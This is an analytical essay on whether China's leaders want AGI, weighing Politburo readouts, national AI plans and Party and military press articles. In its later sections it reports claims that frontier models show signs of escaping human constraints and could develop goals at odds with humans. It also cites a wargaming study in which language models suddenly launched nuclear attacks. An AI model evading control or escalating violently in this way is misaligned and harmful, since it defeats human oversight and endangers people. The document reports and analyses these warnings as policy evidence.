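Paul Triolo of Asia Society relied on the passage about chips and software and reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that for Xi and the Politburo it was "game on for AI supremacy". The passage does convey urgency, but Triolo also attributed a motive to the leaders, a growing belief that Washington means to reach AGI first and use it against China. The readout doesn't mention American intentions, and a government that merely wanted a secure supply of chips for its factories and hospitals could have issued the same instruction. In Sinocism, Bishop concluded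 more narrowly that the passage was bad news for Nvidia and good news for Huawei, which seems to be about as much as the text supports. Another contributor to the forum, Kevin Neville, saw the language of self-reliance and control as China's version of what governments everywhere are doing in an unstable world.

Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute was the only contributor who found support for AGI in the text, though only tacit support, conditional on AGI having economic uses and basic safety mechanisms. Costigan relied on the phrase "paradigm shift", which AI researchers abroad use for leaps in what AI can do. Costigan found it used in several senses in a *People's Daily* article of March 2025, one of which concerned the boundaries of human wisdom. In the readout, however, the phrase refers specifically to scientific research. AI is to lead a change in the research paradigm (科研范式变革),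 which means scientists in other fields using AI to work differently. To read this as support for AGI, Costigan has to assume that the leaders had the wider meaning in mind. The argument works better as a reply to people who think the Party would never permit a machine it might not control, because Xi asked for faster progress and better controls in the same speech and did not treat them as incompatible.

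Two other contributions focused on risk. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment described the phrase "unprecedented risks and challenges" as Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns to date, and expected regulation to follow soon. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, which works on AI safety in China, agreed that the leadership had not previously called AI risks unprecedented. They were more cautious about the consequences, because the standards bodies already had detailed work plans and Xi had not named any technology or scenario. They thought it plausible but unconfirmed that the session had covered the dangers of the most advanced systems.

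Wagner and Zhou's caution looks right. In Chinese, the adjective is half of a matched pair that describes AI's opportunities as 前所未有 (never before seen) and its risks as 前所未遇 (never before met), so some of the adjective's force is probably literary. The warning system is the more substantial addition, and Xi asked for the same three components again in January 2026. By then he was applying them to future industries in general, which suggests a standard approach to new technology rather than a response to advanced AI alone.

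Singer also claims that Xi borrowed the term "global public good" from an international statement by AI safety scientists. Against this, ChinaTalk points out that Xi said "international" (国际), which Xinhua translated as "global", and that he was referring to the benefits of AI, whereas the scientists were writing about safety. ChinaTalk still considers some influence plausible.

Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how closely the readout matched earlier Party messaging, even though the technology had changed so much. The readout does not mention language models, reasoning models, agents, AGI or superintelligence. Toner took these omissions and the choice of Zheng as evidence that the Politburo had no special interest in these subjects, but she acknowledged that the readout was only a brief glimpse and might reflect what the leaders wanted outsiders to see.

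### The choice of speaker

Toner, following Concordia AI, described Zheng as an "old-school machine learning researcher" who works on computer vision and pattern recognition rather than the areas now booming. He helped found an institute of artificial intelligence in 1986, according to Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study*, and later started a well-known Chinese contest for self-driving vehicles.

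It is much less clear that Zheng's field reflects the leaders' interests. Party functionaries help shape the lecture over several months, so its contents may owe as much to them as to the lecturer's research. Zheng's published views are also broader than his specialism. ChinaTalk reports that between 2016 and 2021 he repeatedly described three great challenges for AI: learning without a teacher, understanding the world as people do, and acquiring self-awareness, emotions and the ability to reflect. The third goes beyond most definitions of AGI. If he brought it up in Huairen Hall, the Politburo heard about something more ambitious than chatbots, but there is no way to find out whether he did.

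Other readers draw different conclusions from the same kind of evidence. ChinaTalk notes that both Zheng and Gao Wen have warned about AI's dangers, and compares the Politburo's lecturers to Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneers who became prominent for warning about its risks. Gao also co-wrote a paper on the security risks of AGI, but it was published in 2021, three years after he lectured to the Politburo, so it doesn't show that the leaders have been curious about AGI since 2018.

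Seniority explains the choice of Gao and Zheng at least as well. Gao sat on the committee that advised the government on carrying out its 2017 AI plan, and Zheng had been a chief scientist in the 863 Program, a long-running state programme for strategic technology. Both are members of the Chinese Academy of Engineering.

*People's Daily*'s table of the current Politburo's sessions runs to April 2026, with one session missing. Every outside lecturer in it comes from a university, a state research institute or a Party, government or military body. China's best-known models come from companies, so this practice excludes many of the people who build them, and the absence of a DeepSeek founder is unsurprising. The organisers could still have chosen a language-model specialist from a university. Instead they chose an expert on machine vision and vehicles, which fits the session's title and is slight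 evidence for the applied reading.

### The title and the body

Proponents of the applied reading most readily quote the phrase "application-oriented" from the 2025 readout, where it was deliberately promoted to the title. The 2018 readout had similar language about development "guided by demand", but in the middle of a long paragraph. ChinaTalk takes the change to imply more emphasis on spreading existing technology, and even argues that it "falsifies" the idea that China's AI policy has any single technological goal.

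That conclusion is too strong. The title has three parts, and self-reliance comes first. The instructions in the body start with basic theory and chips before turning to industry. Applications also take up less room than in 2018, when two of the four main paragraphs of Xi's remarks dealt mostly with uses of AI, first in the economy and then in daily life and government. In 2025 a single paragraph covers industrial use, along with data and computing infrastructure. But the amount of text is a poor guide to priorities, since nobody believes Xi has become less interested in applications.

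The title is better understood as an instruction to the officials who must repeat it. Most of them run provinces, cities and ministries. They can put AI into a port or a hospital system, but few could do much to help a laboratory train a frontier model. Leaders who wanted both applications and frontier models would still have reason to stress applications to this audience. Four months later the State Council issued the AI Plus policy, so the title indicated what officials would have to work on next. It is much weaker evidence of what the leaders want from the handful of organisations at the frontier.

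ChinaTalk itself noted that the call to coordinate computing infrastructure and share data is what one might expect to accompany a national push for general intelligence. But AI Plus also needs computing power and data, so the call is consistent with either reading.

### The missing reference to AGI

Toner's observation that the April 2025 readout does not mention general AI deserves weight, even though readouts are short. The 2018 readout named deep learning, the fashionable technique of the day, in a list of AI's new characteristics taken almost verbatim from the 2017 plan. This suggests that a technical term can enter a readout once an official document has approved it. General AI had met that condition by April 2025, because the Politburo had used the term at its economic meeting two years earlier. The drafters' decision not to repeat it is some evidence that they did not consider general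 AI central to their message.

The absence of AGI from a readout is poor evidence of indifference to it, though, because the drafters can cut a remark about AGI as easily as they cut the named dangers in January 2026.

Later sessions have added little on AGI. The *People's Daily* table lists five between June 2025 and April 2026, on Party discipline, religion, online content, future industries and disaster relief. The twenty-seventh session, on 30 July 2026, covered military modernisation. According to Xinhua's readout, Xi called for more military use of unmanned and intelligent technology and for gradually building an "intelligentised" military system, which is again about applying AI.

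In *Politburo gets marching orders for building "future industries"* (2026), Trivium China counted about a quarter of this Politburo's study sessions as concerned with technology, up from around 15 per cent between 2018 and 2023. The share is lower if one counts only sessions with plainly technological titles, which make up four of the 23 that *People's Daily* lists up to that point (basic research, new energy, AI and future industries), or about 17 per cent.

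The future industries session is the most informative of these because the whole speech is public. The speech does not mention general AI, and the only form of AI it mentions is embodied intelligence. Xi advised taking on easier things before harder ones and nearer things before more distant ones. A supporter of the applied reading could fairly cite the speech as better evidence than the April 2025 readout, from which a drafter might have cut the crucial line. But less than two months after Xi gave the speech, the legislature adopted the five-year plan with its clause on general AI.

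## National plans from 2017 to the 15th Five-Year Plan

National plans show outsiders more than readouts do about what officials must carry out, because the government publishes the plans in full and often attaches targets and dates. The three most directly relevant to general AI are the State Council's development plan of July 2017, its AI Plus Opinions of August 2025, and the 15th Five-Year Plan of March 2026.

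### The targets of 2017

In its 2017 plan, the State Council set goals for three dates.

| Year | Technology | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the world's advanced level | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technologies and applications world-leading | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
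| 2030 | Theory, technology and applications world-leading overall; China a main world centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

In English, the 2030 goal often appears as a pledge to make China the world's leading AI innovation centre. The Chinese phrase, 世界主要人工智能创新中心, is a little weaker. 主要 means "main" or "major", and Chinese has no articles, so the phrase could mean the main centre or one of several. The plan does not define it. Under this goal, the plan lists results that China could achieve without building AGI: breakthroughs in brain-inspired, autonomous, hybrid and swarm intelligence, an "important influence" on international research, and a group of world-leading bases for innovation and training.

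An inspector could check only the industry figures, so in practice the phrase commits officials mainly to growth. One of those figures reappeared in March 2026. According to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, Zheng Shanjie, who heads the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, cited a projection that AI-related industries would pass 10 trillion yuan by 2030. That matches the 2017 target, although Zheng may not have been counting the same industries.

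The arrangements for carrying out the plan were firmer than its goals. A leading group on science and technology reform was to coordinate the work, and an office in the science ministry was to run it day to day. Officials had to divide up the tasks, name a responsible unit and set a schedule for each, and undergo annual and mid-term reviews. The State Council also set up a major research project on AI, but it gave no budget and told officials to make full use of existing funds and research bases.

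Supporters of either reading can quote the same sentence from the plan's guiding principles. It makes the integration of AI with the economy, society and defence the "main line" of the work, and a stronger capacity for AI innovation the "main direction of attack".

### The AI Plus Opinions of 2025

The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), generally known as the AI Plus Opinions, is dated 21 August 2025 and was published on 26 August. It covers six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, public well-being, governance, and global cooperation. Its measures range from AI-driven crop breeding to companionship for lonely people.

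The best-known targets concern adoption. The adoption rate of "new-generation intelligent terminals, agents and other applications" should exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Terminals include phones, computers, cars, household appliances and wearable devices with AI built in. Agents are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The State Council did not explain what the 70 per cent is a share of. It could be people, companies or devices. The target may be fairly easy to meet if a phone with an AI assistant counts, but it is extremely ambitious if it means that 70 per cent of companies must have agents doing real work.

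The science ministry ran the 2017 AI plan, whereas the NDRC, an economic planner, coordinates AI Plus. The NDRC is a more natural choice for spreading AI through the economy than for running a research programme, although it also oversees computing infrastructure, which frontier laboratories need.

The Opinions do cover the models themselves. After the six fields come eight supporting measures, and the first is about foundation models, the large general models on which developers build other products. It contains instructions to:

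- strengthen basic theory, and support exploration along several technical paths and new model architectures;
- speed up research into more efficient ways of training and running models;
- improve models' handling of complex tasks;
- set up a system for evaluating what models can do.

Another measure calls for faster work on very large computing clusters. A third encourages researchers to explore AI's "no man's land" (无人区), a phrase that Xi used in the 2018 study session but that was missing from the April 2025 readout. Its return four months later suggests that the leadership was still interested in the unknown frontier.

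The full Chinese text does not contain 通用人工智能, "general AI", or 超级智能, "superintelligence". A search for 强人工智能, "strong AI", produces several hits, but all of them are part of 加强人工智能, "strengthen AI", which contains the same characters. The absence of general AI is weak evidence of indifference to it, because the document is about using AI. It counts more strongly against the view that AI Plus is an AGI programme under another name.

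### The clause of March 2026

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the State Council drafted, contains far more about AI than its predecessor. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, writing in DigiChina's 2026 forum on the plan, counted 52 mentions, compared with six in the 2021 plan. Concordia AI's newsletter gives 30, presumably because it counted passages rather than each use of the term. The Chinese text uses 人工智能 (AI) at least 53 times. Seventeen of those uses are in one box that sets out the AI Plus programme, so the total mostly reflects how much the drafters wrote about applications.

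The clause on general AI, 探索通用人工智能发展路径 ("explore development paths for general AI"), is in chapter 12, in a section on improving models and algorithms. The same sentence first lists multimodal models (which handle images and sound as well as text), agents, embodied intelligence and swarm intelligence.

In the next sentence, the drafters call for "general-purpose large models" (通用大模型) to develop in step with specialised models for particular industries. They evidently thought of general-purpose models as products that companies already make, and of general AI (通用人工智能) as something whose development still had to be worked out. Costigan, in the DigiChina forum, translates 通用人工智能 as "general-purpose AI". That translation is defensible, but if the drafters had meant only AI with many uses, they would hardly have needed to explore how to achieve it. Their wording still doesn't show that they had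 human-level AI in mind.

The clause may also be less of a change than it looks. The AI Plus Opinions had already supported exploring several technical paths, without naming a goal for them. Seven months later, the five-year plan named general AI as the goal. This suggests that general AI had become more acceptable as an official goal, but not that anyone had started a new programme to reach it.

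### How to weigh a sentence in a plan

A five-year plan contains far more instructions than officials can treat as urgent. Readers can judge how seriously officials are likely to take an instruction from its verb, any number and deadline, the body responsible, the funding, and its position in the text.

Verbs form a rough scale. "Explore" (探索) gives permission to try something, and "encourage" (鼓励) adds official approval. "Accelerate" (加快) implies that the work has started and should go faster, but Chorzempa notes that the 2026 plan uses it in point after point, so it is not a strong signal. "Extraordinary measures" (超常规措施) is much rarer and suggests that officials may depart from normal procedure.

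The modifiers attached to "explore" also matter. In the same plan, the drafters wrote "accelerate the exploration of" (加快探索) AI-driven methods of scientific research and "actively explore" (积极探索) the use of digital technology in local health care. For general AI they wrote only "explore", as they did for spring and autumn school holidays. English readers can easily miss this. EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan*, a translation by a project on Chinese legal reform, adds "actively" to "exploring" in the general AI clause and omits it from the health care passage, where the Chinese has it.

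The plan has 20 headline indicators, which make it easier to see when officials miss a target. Each is either "binding" (约束性) or "anticipatory" (预期性), and officials are held more strictly to the binding ones. Grain capacity, energy output and carbon intensity are binding. No indicator measures AI. The closest is an anticipatory target for the digital economy's core industries, which should grow from 10.5 to 12.5 per cent of GDP by 2030.

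Everything in a five-year plan is in a sense due by the end of the period, so a separate date, such as 2027 in the AI Plus Opinions, is more informative. Naming a responsible body is also informative, because otherwise nobody can be held accountable when the task isn't done. National plans seldom include sums of money, so readers usually have to look for them in later documents.

A goal in a chapter title or opening section will reach more officials than one mentioned in half a sentence in the middle of a paragraph. The boxes are also worth reading because drafters often list specific projects there, down to individual dams and railway lines.

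The table applies these tests to the general AI clause, the AI Plus adoption target, and the passage on self-reliance in chips.

| Test | General AI (2026) | AI adoption (2025) | Chips (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb | "Explore": weak | Rates must "exceed" a set level: strong | "Extraordinary measures" for "decisive breakthroughs": very strong |
| Number | None | 70 and 90 per cent, of an unspecified total | None |
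| Deadline | None of its own | 2027 and 2030 | None of its own |
| Responsible body | None | NDRC coordinates; all regions and ministries carry out | None named; the new national system applies |
| Money | None | More fiscal and financial support, no sum | New forms of subsidy to be explored, no sum |
| Position | Half a sentence in chapter 12 | Among the overall goals, on the first page | First section of the chapter on core technologies |

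General AI ranks last or joint last on every test. The adoption target does best overall, even though it doesn't specify a denominator, because it gives officials a figure to report and a deadline.

Adding up the marks would be a mistake, because the chip passage has no number, date or named body, yet few people doubt that Beijing wants its own advanced chips. The verb and the passage's position are the main signs of priority there. Even so, the wording does not show how drastic the measures will be. *Study Times*, in the article that Trivium China used to interpret "extraordinary measures", wrote of new organisational methods and policy tools, and cited American and European chipmaking subsidies as examples of unconventional means. Trivium found no call for massive new subsidies in the documents released at the legislature's 2026 session. The drafters also used 超常规 for the much tamer step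 of creating university courses in AI and chips.

The general AI clause can't fairly be faulted for lacking a number, because planners can count phones but have no accepted unit for progress towards AGI. The lack of any milestone is more significant, because the same plan sets milestones for other uncertain technologies. Its box on frontier science calls for a fault-tolerant universal quantum computer and for fusion experiments with burning deuterium-tritium plasma. The AI entry in that box covers chips, software, model architectures, interpretable algorithms and security, but does not mention general AI.

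But the entry on brain science comes close to it, ending with an instruction to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system" (构建类脑通用智能系统). This is firmer than the "explore" clause because it calls for building a system rather than exploring a path. A search for 通用人工智能 ("artificial general intelligence") misses the phrase, which omits the word for "artificial". Costigan seems to have missed it too, since the forum comment describes the "explore" clause as the closest the plan comes to mentioning AGI. The instruction may also have an established programme behind it, since the 2017 plan listed brain science and brain-inspired computing among the state's major research projects for 2030.

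This is probably better evidence for the frontier reading than the famous clause is. But it is only a few characters at the end of an entry mostly about brain function and brain disease, and it does not specify what the system should be able to do. Brain-inspired computing is also a different line of research from the large language models that most people now associate with AGI. A state that wanted to match OpenAI or Anthropic would have to do much more than fund this research.

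### Three readings of the clause

Schaefer of Trivium China, who read "explore" as a hedge, offers two explanations. Beijing may doubt that building ever larger models is the only way to more general AI, or it may not want to tie national strategy to a contested concept. The surrounding text fits the first explanation quite well, because the drafters also encouraged robotics and swarm intelligence, while the second is harder to test. A government with either motive would still be interested in general AI.

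Concordia AI, in *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, gives more weight to the direction of policy, finding that the previous five-year plan treated AI mainly as a field of frontier research, while the new one focuses on putting AI to productive use. On this account, general AI gained a mention while the overall emphasis moved towards applications. Concordia AI also sees the call to develop general-purpose and specialised models together as a sign that Beijing is not relying on scale alone.

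Costigan called the signalling on AGI "tellingly sparse" but found it equally telling that AGI appeared at all. The premier's annual work report, delivered at the same session of the legislature, did not mention AGI. Costigan concludes that general AI matters enough for the five-year plan but isn't pressing enough for the one-year plan. This argument is good on timing but weaker on seriousness, since a government could spend heavily on a ten-year research goal without listing it among the premier's tasks for the year.

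The three readings are compatible, and together they support a modest conclusion about the four claims that "China wants AGI" can contain. The clause is some evidence of desire. The word "paths" and the lack of any mention in the work report count slightly against nearness, and nothing in the wording suggests priority.

The plan's competitive language does not make up for this. Chorzempa compares that language with American talk of technological dominance, and cites the plan's call to win the "strategic initiative" in "fierce international competition". In the Chinese text, this phrase appears in a general survey of China's situation, not in the chapters on AI. Where the plan applies such language to AI, it calls for seizing the "commanding heights" (制高点) of AI's industrial application. In 2017 the same metaphor had referred to AI science and technology. The 2026 plan still seeks the commanding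 heights of science and technology as a whole, so the drafters had not given up on research, but they described the contest in AI as one over its use.

### Was 2026 the first time?

The 2017 plan already contains 通用人工智能, which Trivium overlooks when it calls the clause the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national document. Concordia AI more carefully calls the clause the first appearance of the term in such a document since a Politburo mention in 2023.

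A narrower version of Trivium's claim is defensible. The 2017 phrase is ambiguous, but on any reading it calls only for theories and models. The 2026 plan, which covers the whole economy, calls in its main text for the country to develop general AI. That is new among these three documents, though "first explicit reference" overstates it.

### Very large computing clusters

Supporters of both readings can also cite the plan's provision for very large computing clusters (超大规模智算集群). Laboratories train the most capable models on many thousands of chips working together, so a state serious about AGI would want such clusters. But putting agents and intelligent devices into use almost everywhere would also take a huge amount of computing power. The clusters perhaps fit the frontier reading slightly better, because companies can serve ordinary users from many smaller data centres, while a big training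 run is harder to split between sites.

The rest of the section on computing is about getting more out of scarce hardware. It covers a national system for monitoring and allocating capacity, leasing, government purchases of computing services, and lower costs for small companies. Schaefer, in the DigiChina forum, connects this to American export controls. Local governments had built data centres to meet official targets, often without checking whether there was demand or enough electricity, and many companies and agencies still kept their own machines. A state-backed think tank puts China's cloud utilisation rate at about 28 per cent, compared with roughly 60 per cent in the United States. Pooling the chips would help both hospitals and frontier laboratories. A programme that put AGI first would presumably reserve a large share for a few laboratories, but the plan contains no such instruction.

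The verb for the clusters changed between the two documents. In August 2025 the State Council wanted to "accelerate" the technical breakthroughs and construction. The five-year plan instead tells officials to 论证 building them, which means to study whether and how to do it. The change could be a retreat, plausibly because of the shortage of advanced chips. But the plan uses the same verb for an international research station on the Moon and several large water projects, so it may simply mark the stage at which the state appraises an expensive project before paying for it. In that case, the new verb would indicate more serious intent than "accelerate", because the clusters would have moved closer to becoming a state project.

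### What officials have taken up so far

Implementation is easiest to trace for AI Plus. The industry ministry and several other bodies have applied it to factories in the *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, which CSET has published in English. They plan to select 1,000 benchmark enterprises.

Chongqing, a large municipality in the south-west, shows how a local government can adapt national targets. In December 2025 the city issued an action plan to carry out the State Council Opinions, aiming for 70 per cent adoption by 2026, a year ahead of the national target, and 80 per cent by 2027. The Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), the city's AI plan for 2026–2030, then repeated the national target of 90 per cent by 2030 and added a local target of 250 billion yuan for the core industries of the "intelligent economy".

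The general AI clause gives a city much less to copy. An official in Chongqing can promise to reach 70 per cent a year early, but the call to explore a path sets no similar target to beat. If the clause leads to anything, it will more likely be through a national research programme or a specialised institute, which can take time to appear. Even Chongqing's AI plan came more than four months after the legislature's vote.

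## Leaders' speeches and articles in the Party and military press

Speeches and press articles can include warnings and explanations that would not fit in a plan, though they set no targets. The most striking recent example is a warning that AI could threaten human survival, in an article on AI governance in *Qiushi*, the Central Committee's journal. Whether this warning shows that China's leaders now believe in AGI depends on who wrote it, for whom and why.

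### The *Qiushi* article of November 2026

*如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, or "How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance", appeared on 16 November 2026 in the year's 22nd issue, under the heading "Focus on AI" (关注人工智能). The by-line is Qing Yuan (青原). The article's three numbered parts cover the challenges, the shortcomings of present arrangements, and the remedies.

The warning comes at the end of a list of risks in the first part, after deepfakes, automated attacks on water and power networks, and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan finds it more alarming still that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The author writes that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations, and major risks that threaten human survival might even emerge.

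In the next sentence, Qing Yuan observes that all these risks cross borders quickly and that no single country can cope with them. Qing Yuan therefore presents the threat to survival as one more reason for international cooperation, the subject of the article, and offers no separate remedy for it. The proposals include computing power and training for developing countries, better tools for tracing software flaws and detecting deepfakes, and red lines, which are left unspecified. Qing Yuan advises governments to start with "low-sensitivity" subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. The author also wants to leave industry reasonable room to experiment, and does not suggest slowing frontier research.

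The key phrase can also be translated more mildly. In English, an intelligence explosion is a process in which AI systems design successively better AI systems until they far surpass people. The Chinese word 爆发 can describe a volcanic eruption, the outbreak of a war or any sudden boom. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), some Chinese readers understand the phrase more loosely as an "intelligence burst", which would mean only that AI is improving very fast. This looser sense is fairly common. For example, an article that *Qiushi*'s website carried in June 2026 uses 爆发 for the boom in deep learning.

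The context somewhat favours the stricter sense, because Qing Yuan has already said that AI can improve itself and that advanced agents show signs of continuous "self-evolution" (自我进化). The idea was also familiar in Chinese industry by then. jacquesthibs reports that the AI company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". The choice of translation affects only how the danger would arise, since both versions include the misaligned goals and the threat to survival.

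### Who is Qing Yuan?

The by-line gives no title or affiliation, so it may be an institutional pen name. Party organs often publish under invented personal names that sound like abbreviations of the organ or of a slogan. Tsai and Kao's *Secret Codes of Political Propaganda* (2013) traces the habit to the Cultural Revolution, when a group from Peking and Tsinghua universities wrote as Liang Xiao, which sounds like "two schools". The Party's Organization Department, which manages personnel, now writes as Zhong Zuwen. China Media Project's *Pen Names for Power Struggles* (2022) explains that the name stands for "article of the Organization Department". Party members recognise the unit behind the name, but other readers may think it belongs to a journalist.

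In *The Chinese Communist Party's Use of Homophonous Pen Names*, Gitter and Fang (2018) concluded that the names they investigated represent the views of the parent organ, although *People's Daily*'s premium commentaries carry more authority. They advise analysts to identify new names by learning the history of established ones and looking for shared components. *Zhong*, for instance, often stands for "central", *wen* for "article" and *ping* for "commentary". The Diplomat's *Pseudonyms with Chinese Characteristics* (2017), a short version of their research, says such a by-line means "it's the government talking". That is a little broad, since the organ behind the name is usually a single department or newspaper.

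This method reveals little about Qing Yuan, because neither syllable is one of the usual components. The name does sound like 清源, "clear the source", which is half of an idiom about getting to the root of a problem. In October 2010 *People's Daily* ran four articles by "Zheng Qingyuan" (郑青原), a name that comes from the same idiom and ends in the same two characters as the *Qiushi* by-line. Tsai and Kao link it to conservatives who opposed political reform, and a scholar at a government think tank told them that Hu Jintao, then the Party leader, had organised the team behind the name. But the two by-lines appeared 16 years apart, and only the shared characters connect them.

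Qing Yuan is not among the writing teams that Tsai and Kao identified, and the Party does not publish a list of who uses which pen name. The article follows the structure they describe as normal for such teams, raising a problem, analysing it and solving it, but so do a great many other official essays. Qing Yuan could be a pen name for *Qiushi*'s editors or another Party body, or an individual writer.

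### How much authority the warning has

Even if Qing Yuan were confirmed as a pen name, it might not represent the Politburo's views. *Qiushi* has long used the by-line Qiu Shi (秋石), a near-homophone of its own title, and according to Tsai and Kao that by-line is commonly believed to reflect the views of the editorial department. If Qing Yuan is a second house name, the obvious inference is that the worry about human survival is the editors' rather than the leadership's.

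On the other hand, sensitive articles go through many checks. A former propaganda chief in Shenzhen counted six stages between outline and publication for writing-team articles. Leaders sometimes intervene over a single sentence, as when Jiang Zemin had one removed from a *People's Daily* editorial in 1991. Editors at the Central Committee's journal would hardly print a warning about human survival if they expected the leadership to object. The article is therefore good evidence that the Party permits this view, but much weaker evidence that its leaders hold it.

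According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who co-wrote the Carnegie study of China's AI policy, calls the sentence the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. In the same post, jacquesthibs mentions a likely reply, that the article may represent only the journal's view and not a change of policy. Both can be true, because Sheehan is comparing publications, not claiming that policy has changed. The closest comparable example is probably a *People's Daily* interview from January 2026, in which a scientist gave equally grave warnings. The *Qiushi* warning, however, is not attributed to an expert from whom the Party could easily distance itself.

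*Qiushi*'s website reused the article on 27 November under the title *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* ("Jointly build a fair and reasonable global AI governance system"). The web editors reprinted the part on remedies almost word for word and left out the sentence about survival. Their selection shows which part they thought worth repeating, and phrases enter the official vocabulary through repetition. Leaving out the sentence was not a retraction, since they dropped the first two parts entirely and linked to the original.

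The same website had carried a very different view five months earlier. In *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, a set of essays from the theory journal *Hongqi Wengao*, Yang Jianlei described AI as a new kind of production tool, without consciousness, values or moral responsibility. Yang listed panic about machines replacing people among the misconceptions that could lead to strategic misjudgement. Yang and Qing Yuan do not strictly contradict each other, because an AI could pursue the wrong goals without being conscious. But an official who read both would not find a settled Party line on AI's ultimate dangers.

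### More and less authoritative texts

Xi's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 has far more authority. Qing Yuan quotes it twice and calls it fundamental guidance. A Xinhua commentary on the speech, *让人工智能不断增进全人类福祉、推动人类文明进步*, summarises its four points: open innovation, awareness of risk, exchange between cultures, and better global governance.

The Xinhua commentary says AI should be a "trusted tool" of humanity and that governments should build a system of laws, technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. This list extends the formula from the April 2025 study session. The commentary distinguishes AI's "derived" risks from "endogenous" ones, which presumably arise from the technology itself. Endogenous risks could include AI escaping control, but the commentary does not mention general AI, superintelligence or human survival.

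In *Qiushi*, Qing Yuan copies this passage on risk nearly verbatim but replaces Xinhua's closing aim of keeping AI "safe and controllable" (安全可控) with keeping it "always under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下). Xinhua was summarising, so Xi may have used either phrase. Xi's authority supports Qing Yuan's remedies but not the sentence about survival, which has no counterpart in Xinhua's account of the speech.

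China's record of Xi's meeting with Donald Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 is next in authority. It is a government statement, but a diplomatic one. Catherine Thorbecke's "The AI arms race has a new front" (December 2026) reports that the Chinese account has the two countries keeping AI "always under human control", the formula *Qiushi* had printed three days earlier. jacquesthibs describes the record as short and of little help on the "joint guardrails" that Trump announced the next day. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions, but Voice of America (November 2026) noted in "US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI..." that neither side put this in a written statement. Human control of AI is therefore an official Chinese position, but the view that AI threatens human survival is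 not.

Although the *People's Daily* is the Party's most important newspaper, its interview is less authoritative than any of these texts. In *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence"), published on 9 January 2026, Peng Fei, a staff commentator, talks with Zeng Yi, who works at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. Peng's involvement gives the interview slightly more standing than an ordinary expert article, but the warnings in it are Zeng's.

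In the English excerpts published in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng warns that a superintelligence could amplify even small deviations from human values, with catastrophic consequences. Current training methods, which rely on human feedback, would probably not work on such a system. Qing Yuan draws no conclusion about speed, but Zeng says it is better to slow down and lay a foundation for safety.

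Zeng's definitions may matter more for the wider dispute than the warnings do. Zeng defines general AI as an information-processing tool that approaches or reaches human-level intelligence and has broad prospects for application, and superintelligence as something that surpasses people in every respect and would develop its own consciousness. The 2023 *People's Daily* commentary had used general AI for systems that can do several kinds of task, whereas Zeng's definition, which the newspaper published in January 2026, requires intelligence at or near human level. One scientist's definition does not bind the drafters of the five-year plan, but it appeared only two months before the plan and makes it a little more likely that they had something like AGI in mind.

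Gao Wen's *People's Daily* article of February 2025, which described a transition from weak to strong AI, has about the same standing, as a signed piece by an eminent scientist. It is more direct evidence of belief than a warning, because Gao stated where he thought the technology was going and readers do not have to infer his view from his fears.

The *PLA Daily* article of January 2025 comes last, as a contribution by two professors, Rong and Hu, to the newspaper's forum section. They devoted several passages to loss of control. They cited the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said he had never seen a less intelligent thing control a more intelligent one, and a wargaming study in which language models suddenly launched nuclear attacks. They asked whether anyone could safely give AGI the authority to fire weapons, and concluded that AI must stay under human control.

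The translator of *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* notes that professors Rong and Hu wrote out the Chinese term once and then switched to the English abbreviation "AGI", and takes this as a sign that they meant transformative AI. The editor's note supports that reading by describing AGI as on a par with human intelligence. But Rong and Hu also call large language models "a representative form of AGI", so they did not use the abbreviation consistently. The translator also found no visible follow-up to the article. Military writing on AI in 2025 and 2026 turned to practical matters such as procurement and the use of DeepSeek's models.

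### From warning to belief

These warnings are some evidence that officials take AGI seriously. Nobody spends much effort warning about a technology they consider impossible, and a censored press would be unlikely to cover dangers that its supervisors thought ridiculous.

But a danger can deserve a warning even if it is only possible, and governments prepare for many disasters that they do not expect. Qing Yuan writes that AI "may" develop goals of its own and that a threat to survival "may even" appear. Other Chinese authors have discussed extinction while doubting that the technology is close. In *Existential Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Yao and Zhang (2024) argue that such risks depend on achieving general AI or superintelligence, and that obstacles remain, but they still want international cooperation on AI safety.

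Qing Yuan's statement about today's frontier models is better evidence because it describes the present and is not hedged with "may". Someone who thinks that models are already beginning to escape human constraints is probably not thinking about a remote future. But a model can evade its instructions while far below human level in most tasks, so the statement is stronger evidence of concern about current systems than of a forecast about AGI.

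The weakest step is from taking AGI or superintelligence seriously to wanting to build it. Zeng takes superintelligence seriously and wants developers to go more slowly. Rong and Hu urged readers to guard against a surprise attack by an adversary's AGI, which is a reason to study AGI whether or not China builds it. Fear doesn't rule out ambition, since the most publicised warnings in the United States come from people who work at frontier companies. But we can't infer from a text that expresses only fear whether its author wants to build such a system.

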